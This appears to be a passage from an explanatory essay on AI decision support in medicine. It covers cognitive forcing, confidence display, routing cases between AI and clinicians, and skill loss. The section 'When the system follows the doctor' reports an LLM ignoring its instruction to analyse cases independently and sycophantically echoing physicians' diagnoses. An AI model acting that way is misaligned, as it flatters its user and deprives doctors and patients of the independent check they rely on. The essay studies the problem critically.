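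This is evidence against making doctors answer first, but it is not very strong. The researchers tested several secondary outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and for this one they used a simple test that treats a physician's four or so cases as if they came from different physicians. A more basic limit is that the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI did much better than the physicians did unaided, so any arrangement that led physicians to follow it more closely would have raised their scores. The trial therefore shows how well each order gets physicians to adopt good advice, but provides little evidence on whether it protects them from bad advice, which is the purpose of cognitive forcing.

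Physicians in the AI-second group made good use of the system. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. In eight cases the score rose from zero to the maximum of four, while 11 of the 12 falls were by a single point.

Still, people who have committed to an answer may look for agreement. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interface designs, one participant said of a late stage in the process, "I had already made my mind up".

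### When the system follows the doctor

The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but after reading the transcripts, they suspected that it was not doing so.

The researchers took a random sample of 29 cases from each group, all from two of the six patient stories, and checked how often the AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did so 48 per cent of the time when the AI had received those diagnoses along with the case, and 3 per cent of the time (once in 29) when it had received only the case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent. This analysis was done after the trial, on a small sample, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to be explained by chance.

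LLMs tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. According to Everett and colleagues, a likely cause is that training methods reward answers people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly.

A system that repeats a doctor's view is much less useful than one that gives an independent opinion. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 cases out of 100 and a system is right in 90, with unrelated errors. The system would be right in 22 or 23 of the 25 cases she gets wrong. If it repeated her view half the time, it could correct only about 11 of them, and its agreement would make her more confident in the mistakes it repeated. The overlap in the trial was less harmful than that because the AI listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still have room for the right one.

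The problem seems fairly easy to fix. Software could send the system the case alone, store its analysis, and only then send it the doctor's answer. The doctor would still judge first, but her answer couldn't influence the system's initial analysis. A doctor using an ordinary chatbot can get much the same protection by describing the case without saying what she suspects.

### Cases to compare

Another way to make people think about an answer is to give them something to check it against. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* by Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), a system names a diagnosis for a chest X-ray and shows four other X-rays in which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis. The method is named after two-factor security because the system has to retrieve suitable images and the doctor has to see that they match the patient's.

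The researchers tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each kind of help. The AI was correct on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and comparison cases | 69% | 27% |

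In Solomon and colleagues' study, accuracy across all cases was about 55 per cent with the comparison cases and 52 per cent with the diagnosis alone. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the comparison cases may have made no difference. A physician who copied every AI diagnosis would have scored 67 per cent. Solomon and colleagues report that the comparison cases produced the highest overall accuracy, 70 per cent, but that is roughly the figure for cases where the AI was right.

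The comparison cases did not help physicians catch errors either. This is not very surprising, since four clear examples of the wrong diagnosis don't show what the right one looks like. A doctor might learn more from seeing examples of two or three rival diagnoses side by side.

The researchers also report that physicians with low confidence were right about 30 per cent of the time with comparison cases, 15 per cent with the diagnosis alone and 10 per cent with a heat map. This would be valuable if it held up, because unsure doctors need help most. But the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the help, which may have changed who counted as unsure, so the three groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

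### Time, irritation and habit

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did not seem to mind answering first. In the AI-second group, 98 per cent enjoyed working with the system and 95 per cent said they would use it in their daily work, almost the same as in the AI-first group. But these physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, and they did not have patients waiting.

The physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. The difference could be due to chance, but when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients. An extra 30 seconds per scan would add 50 minutes for a radiologist who reads 100 scans.

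The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, interviewed for *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate some friction, but says people usually abandon demanding systems in routine work. Much of medicine is both high-stakes and routine. A doctor who can't abandon the system may type the first plausible diagnosis to get past the screen, or answer her messages during the delay, in which case cognitive forcing would slow her down without making her think through the case.

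These experiments can't show how soon that would happen. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the task in Buçinca and colleagues' study, 10 to 15 minutes on Solomon and colleagues' survey, and an hour in Everett and colleagues' sessions. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures with a positive effect, but note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, urges caution about claims of "small nudge, big effect" for such simple measures.

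Raees and Papangelis also found that in 20 of their 22 experiments, people answered before seeing the AI's advice, so that researchers could measure how far the advice changed their answers. Much of what is known about overreliance therefore comes from people who had already judged for themselves. Answering first may reduce overreliance but clearly does not remove it, and people who see the AI's advice first may be more prone to it than these experiments suggest.

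A hospital could limit the extra work for doctors by having them judge first only where it is likely to help. The system might ask for the doctor's own answer when a mistake would be dangerous, or on a random sample of cases, and show its recommendation immediately otherwise. It could also withhold its less certain outputs, as discussed in the next section. Communications of the ACM describes a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that instead adapts to the person. It uses test questions to estimate how heavily someone will rely on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it most.

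## Showing confidence and dividing the cases

If a hospital wants doctors to check a system only where checking is likely to help, it needs to tell doubtful outputs from safe ones. The obvious guide is the system's stated confidence, such as the 80 per cent beside the suspected clot. The usefulness of that figure depends on how well it matches the system's accuracy, how the doctor interprets it, and how well she judges her own ability.

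The system and the doctor can each be well or badly calibrated. The doctor also needs to be able to tell when the system is right, which is a separate skill. A doctor who knows her own limits may still believe a fluent wrong answer, and one who is good at spotting the system's errors may be far too sure of her own diagnoses.

A well-calibrated system does not automatically make its users well calibrated. In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, told participants so, and tested whether they understood. Even so, people were wrong 29 per cent of the time when they reported that a statement was definitely false, and 16 per cent of the time when they reported that it was definitely true.

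### Two systems that are right equally often

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose two systems each diagnose the same 100 patients and get 90 right. The first shows 90 per cent confidence every time. The second shows 99 per cent for 80 of the patients and 54 per cent for the other 20. Both are well calibrated, because 99 per cent of 80 is 79.2 and 54 per cent of 20 is 10.8, for a total of 90.

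The Brier score from the experiment on house prices, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), shows the difference between them. The first system scores

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

For a calibrated system, the average squared gap at confidence p works out as p(1 − p), so the second system scores

0.8 × (0.99 × 0.01) + 0.2 × (0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 0.058

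The second system's score is lower because it puts most of its errors in one small group of patients.

| | Patients | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| First system, 90% confident | 100 | 10 |
| Second system, 99% confident | 80 | 0.8 |
| Second system, 54% confident | 20 | 9.2 |

The first system gives a doctor no reason to check one patient rather than another. If each check takes five minutes, checking everyone takes more than eight hours. Checking 20 patients at random takes 100 minutes and finds about two errors. With the second system, she can spend the same 100 minutes on the 20 doubtful patients, who account for about nine of the ten errors.

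She still has to correct the errors, and patients who are hard for the system to diagnose may be hard for her too. If she diagnoses the 20 herself and gets 15 right, the total number of correct diagnoses rises from 90 to about 94. If she gets only 10 right, the total falls slightly. But the system's answers for these patients are much easier to improve on than its answers overall. By the rule for joint accuracy given earlier, she improves on a system that is 90 per cent accurate only if the share of errors she fixes is more than nine times the share of right answers she spoils. When the system is 54 per cent accurate, it only has to be more than about 1.2 times that share.

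### What readers think a model knows

Chat assistants usually give an answer and an explanation without a confidence score, so readers have to guess from the text how sure to be. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information this loses. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see. They then showed each of 301 people 40 of the models' answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

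One of their measures, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. (If ties count as half, the first system in the example above scores 0.5 and the second about 0.9.) The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 or 0.60, so they missed most of what the internal probabilities showed about which answers were likely to be wrong.

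Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions to get an even spread of confidence levels. As a result, the two models that answered exam questions were right only about half the time, which is less than most people would expect from a chatbot. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, though, because readers had plenty of right and wrong answers to tell apart.

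The researchers also varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were less confident in the answer when the wording was less certain. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging which answers were right. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, so one extra paragraph can be enough to raise trust. This may partly explain why, in the later skin-cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, an LLM's written reasons did more harm than a bare diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

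Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. A model that has already written an answer may also be more likely to continue with text that supports it. Neither cause is specific to the models they tested, but newer models may express uncertainty better.

One fix is to make a model's wording match its internal probability of being correct. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two matched, readers were much better at judging the models' accuracy. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so nobody used an assistant that worked this way. The matched wording also did not help people answer the exam questions, because most of them knew too little about the subjects. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right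 on 39 per cent of the same questions. A warning that the model is unsure is more useful to a doctor who can respond by ordering a scan or asking a colleague.

### Hiding the doubtful outputs

A system can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. Designers often assume that people who get no output will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians in nine US states, using the same kind of cases as in their earlier study of heat maps. The clinicians judged whether each patient had each of the same three conditions, and this time they also chose treatments.

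The AI made 135 predictions about 45 patients. The researchers picked out 28 that were mostly wrong, with an average accuracy of 10 per cent. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. All the clinicians had first judged three patients without AI. The table shows how they did on the 28 conditions that the AI mostly got wrong.

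| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient did not have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Hiding the bad predictions undid most of the damage to diagnosis and about half of the damage to treatment. It worked by preventing false alarms. Clinicians still missed more conditions than they had without AI, although that difference could be due to chance. They also missed about a third more necessary treatments, a statistically significant increase.

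Suppose the screen for the breathless man shows low probabilities for pneumonia and heart failure and a blank for a clot. His doctor might take the blank to mean that a clot is unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm that a blank meant neither "yes" nor "no", but they suspect that some still read it as a "no". The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. The clinicians always did the cases without AI before the cases with it, so practice or tiredness could also explain part of the difference.

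A hospital that hides doubtful outputs should therefore measure missed diagnoses separately, because they can increase while overall accuracy barely changes. The damage may also be greater with a real system, because Jabbour and colleagues chose the bad predictions by hand, knowing the right answers, and a real system has to identify them without knowing the answers.

### Letting the system decide the confident cases

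The same experiment gives a reason to take some decisions away from the clinicians. On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, the AI was right 91 per cent of the time. The clinicians were right 80 per cent of the time without AI and about 85 per cent with it, so they would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

If the hospital had accepted those 107 predictions as final and left only the other 28 cases to clinicians, who were right about 66 per cent of the time without AI, about 86 per cent of all the diagnoses would have been correct. The figure was about 81 per cent when clinicians made every decision with the bad predictions hidden, and 75 per cent for the AI alone. The 86 per cent is a rough estimate that depends on the researchers' perfect knowledge of which predictions to hide, but it shows why dividing the cases can work better than having a person review all of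 them.

Dividing cases in this way is called routing. It is the best argument for an answer-giving design, because the system takes over only the cases in which it is more accurate than the person. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for finding those cases. If x is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, following the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is how often people are right after seeing x, the system should decide when

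max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

To estimate V(x), the researchers had 1,501 people check 30 factual statements each. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy, and saw probabilities from GPT-4o, which had no web access. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so their input was useful. When the AI's probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it.

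The researchers used these results to predict how accurate different arrangements would be.

| Arrangement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

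In a second experiment with new participants, the researchers tested every arrangement in the table except full automation. Accuracy came within 1.6 points of each prediction. Routing did best, and showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made no detectable difference. This is not surprising, since a probability close to 50 per cent gives them very little information.

They also tested a simpler display, for settings where people make every decision, with only three probability levels, like a traffic light. Predicted accuracy with this display was 73.2 per cent, almost the same as with exact probabilities. An assistant may therefore not need to show doctors fine differences in confidence, provided the levels are well calibrated.

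People did worse than the AI on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They gave the AI's probability about the right weight. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 per cent chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent chance, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own information.

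An earlier study of radiologists, by a team that included Agarwal and Moehring, found different mistakes. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and did not allow for the overlap between its information and their own. If a radiologist and an AI both flag an X-ray because of the same shadow, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The team's recommendation was still similar. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

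Better AI leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would send people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. It is also based on members of the public checking facts that are mostly on Wikipedia. A doctor who can examine the patient has information that the system lacks, so she may remain useful for longer.

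### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence for routing in medicine comes from MASAI, a randomised breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this practice with a system that used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader.

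The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2 per cent of scans scored 10, so for most women the AI replaced the second radiologist. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before turning on the marks.

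The table combines these results with the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
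| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and hardly any more women had a false alarm. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. They would probably have become more common if the single readers had been missing dangerous tumours. They were less common with AI, though this could be due to chance, as the margin of error ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore met its main aim of ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more.

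Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 had not spread beyond the tissue where they began, and some of these may not have needed treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

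The trial also does not show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the scores and marks may have helped radiologists read better. Hernström and colleagues wanted high scores to make radiologists more alert to cancer and low scores to make them less likely to raise a false alarm, which they call a "beneficial bias". The same kind of influence misled radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier, but the AI in MASAI was accurate enough for the overall effect to be good.

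Radiologists still made every final decision, and they often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the highest-risk group, about 1 per cent of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant about 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. In AJMC (2026), Gommers said that the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists' workload, but not to replace them. MASAI therefore supports letting AI decide where a second opinion is needed, which is a more modest change than letting it clear scans without a human reader.

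### What routing needs

Breast screening suits routing unusually well, partly because hospitals eventually learn who had cancer. The MASAI trial used tissue samples and a regional cancer registry to identify cases. Without outcomes like these, nobody can check whether a system that reports 99 per cent confidence is right 99 per cent of the time, or recalibrate it if it isn't. Feedback can be slow even with a registry. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out more than three years later.

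Feedback may also help people work better with AI. AI-supported screening found 20 per cent more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women, and 29 per cent more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI as they saw what happened to the women they recalled, although the difference could be due to chance.

Routing also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. MASAI used one version of one AI system and one manufacturer's X-ray machines. The AI's developers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of scans, yet only 7.2 per cent scored 10. That may reflect the women who came for screening, but a new machine could shift the scores in the same way, and fewer women would then get a second reader without anyone having decided on it. Calibration can fail much more badly. According to Sánchez, the Epic Sepsis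 Model, the warning system described earlier, had an AUC of only 0.63 when researchers tested it on outside data. A hospital that used its scores to decide which patients a doctor should see would have missed many of the sickest.

The hardest requirement is that the system's errors fall mostly in the cases it marks as doubtful. Suppose the second system in the earlier example reports 99 per cent confidence for 80 patients but is right for only 95 per cent of them. The expected number of errors in that group is then 4 instead of 0.8, and a doctor who checks only the other 20 patients will miss them all.

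One result in MASAI shows where such errors might occur. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without it found 40. The difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study did not support the idea that the AI gives these cancers low scores. But if an AI did underrate one type of cancer, most women with that type would have their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two, and the overall detection rate could still go up.

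A hospital can look for confident errors by also having doctors check a random sample of the cases that the system would normally decide. In 200 such cases, it should expect about two errors if the system is 99 per cent accurate and ten if it is 95 per cent accurate, a large enough difference to notice. The doctors should record their own answers before seeing the system's.

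## What happens to skill

To check a sample of the system's confident answers, doctors must still be able to diagnose those patients without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to erode this kind of ability in the people who are supposed to step in. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to hospitals with few changes.

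Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator becomes more like the beginner. She then has to take over when the plant is behaving oddly and needs unusual handling. Her knowledge of the plant will have faded too, because people remember best what they use often.

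Bainbridge expected later generations of operators to be worse off, because former manual operators were running the automated plants of the time and their successors would never get the same practice. Watching the machine would not provide it, since even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also had to judge whether the automation was doing the job well, even though companies had installed it because it did the job better than the operators did.

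Dividing cases by confidence could affect a doctor similarly. If the system takes 80 easy patients and leaves her the 20 doubtful ones, she no longer sees the ordinary cases that teach doctors what a typical clot or pneumonia looks like. She would still get far more practice than an operator who takes over twice a year.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

An experienced doctor who does badly when the AI system is down may have lost a skill, while a trainee who does badly may never have learned it. Either of them may instead be able to do the job but have stopped trying as hard because they are used to the system catching what they miss. Effort might recover within days, but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild, and one never learned takes training.

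The clearest example of skill loss comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

People can also do worse on their own after only a few minutes with a tool. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had an AI assistant that had been given the solutions, and others worked alone. Everyone then did three more problems without help. In an experiment with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, and the others solved 77 per cent.

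An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its method exaggerated the difference. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group working alone, while the AI helped equally weak participants in the other group meet that cutoff.

People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so the participants who had AI had either missed useful practice or tried less hard at the end. There is some evidence that they tried less hard. In the earlier experiment, they skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent for the others. In the larger experiment, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than a doctor treating a patient would.

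In the larger experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints or clarification. People who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the group that never had one. Both groups had worked alone, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with. Similar differences may explain part of the gap between hints and answers, although all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

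### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and patients whose doctors find more of them have a lower risk of bowel cancer later. AI systems can mark anything that looks like a polyp on the video as the doctor works.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) explains that the centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. Budzyń's team compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

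In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori, a physician at the University of Oslo, worked on both studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 past colonoscopies | 7 with 100 to 1,000, and 6 with more than 1,000 |
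| What counted as a success | Finding at least one adenoma | Finding at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked unaided | On some days, while using AI on others | After giving up AI altogether |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Unaided success rate afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Odds of success, relative to before AI | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The recorded differences between patients don't explain the fall in adenoma detection in the Polish study. Men are more likely than women to have adenomas, and the share of patients who were men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should have raised detection. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27 per cent without adjustment for such differences and by 31 per cent with it.

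But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to be examined without AI. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have contributed to the decline.

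The extra adenomas that doctors missed were probably not the most dangerous. Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per procedure. They found cancer in 0.8 per cent of procedures before the AI was introduced and 1.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. If they mainly missed very small growths, a similar change would not have shown up in the Norwegian study, which counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. That study also relied on doctors' estimates of size, whereas adenomas have to be confirmed in a laboratory.

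In Norway, AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their success rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. The difference between the first and last figures mostly reflects a change in which doctors did the procedures. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the final phase. The other four doctors' success rate rose from 37.5 to 38.8 per cent. After allowing for differences between doctors and patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the odds of success.

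The AI may still have harmed these doctors' skills. On average, about 17 months passed between their first-phase and last-phase procedures, and they might have been expected to improve in that time. No comparison group trained entirely without AI, so nobody can tell whether the AI held them back.

The experienced Norwegian doctors did not find more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their steady results are therefore weak evidence about doctors who use it heavily.

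The most important difference between the studies may be timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Such a recovery would fit lower effort better than lost skill. The Polish doctors averaged 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they might well have started to look less carefully. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the polyps.

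The two studies are therefore compatible. Regular use of AI may make doctors less careful on days without it, but a period of use does not seem to cause a large, lasting drop in how many of the bigger polyps they find. Neither conclusion is firm. Sánchez classes findings from before-and-after studies like the Polish one as signals that still need testing. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and test both groups unaided during and after the trial.

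Even if the Polish fall is real, patients as a whole may still benefit. In a meta-analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of procedures with AI and 36.7 per cent without. If AI raises detection by 8 points when doctors use it and lowers it by 6 when they don't, overall detection rises as long as they use it in more than 6/(6 + 8), or 43 per cent, of procedures. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors in those trials had also become less careful without AI, part of the 8-point gap came from worse unassisted work, and the true benefit is smaller.

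### Learning with an assistant

People who learn a job with AI from the beginning have no earlier skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study funded by the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this on 52 software engineers. The engineers had to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write both programs in full. They all then took a quiz without AI.

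The engineers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others scored 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, although four of the 26 engineers without AI ran out of time on the second program.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had made more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library worked. This is a concern if people are expected to check AI-written code, since checking requires finding errors.

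Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers at work and sorted those with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
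| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33 per cent. The lowest-scoring group asked plenty of questions, but used them to get the program working rather than to find out why it had failed.

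These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant. The curious or capable ones may have asked better questions, and would have scored well however they used it. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged some to hand the work to the assistant. The quiz came immediately afterwards, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later.

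Some other evidence supports this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked the AI for help made no detectable difference after controlling for that effort and for initial ability.

An assistant can even improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had been given an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once the assistant was gone. Again, participants had chosen how to use it.

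Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* by comparing two versions of an assistant. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version, or only their textbooks and notes. The tutoring version included material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The practice sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum.

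According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. Students with the tutor did 127 per cent better than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam.

The tutor therefore prevented the harm but did not teach students more than a textbook did. The students' practice marks were also a very poor guide to what they had learned. A hospital that judged trainees by their work with AI could likewise misjudge their skill, and the trainees might not correct the error, since the students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

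### Explanations that teach

A doctor may learn from an AI system as she works with it, even when learning isn't her goal. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested which displays allow this. They asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. A simulated AI explained a relevant fact ("Avocados are a significant source of fat"), with or without recommending one of the meals. Later, people answered a question that depended on the same fact, without help.

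The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

learning = (score afterwards − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 50 to 67 per cent has gained 17 of a possible 50 points, or 34 per cent of the possible improvement. For people who got worse, the researchers divided the change by their starting score. They tested each design in a separate experiment, in which the same people also answered some questions without AI and learned only whether they were right.

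| What the AI showed | Learning with AI | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Only the explanation without a recommendation taught people significantly more than working alone, and a repeat of that experiment with new participants gave the same result. All three designs improved people's answers while they were using the AI, so leaving out the recommendation did not seem to reduce accuracy. Gajos and Mamykina think having to work out which meal the fact supports forces people to take it in.

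Answering first did not help people learn, another disappointing result for cognitive forcing. But on other questions in the same experiment, people answered, found out whether they were right, and then read the same kind of explanation. Their learning score was 0.35. They may have taken feedback on their own answer more seriously than an AI's suggestion. If doctors respond the same way, finding out what was actually wrong with a patient would teach them more than reading what the system suspected.

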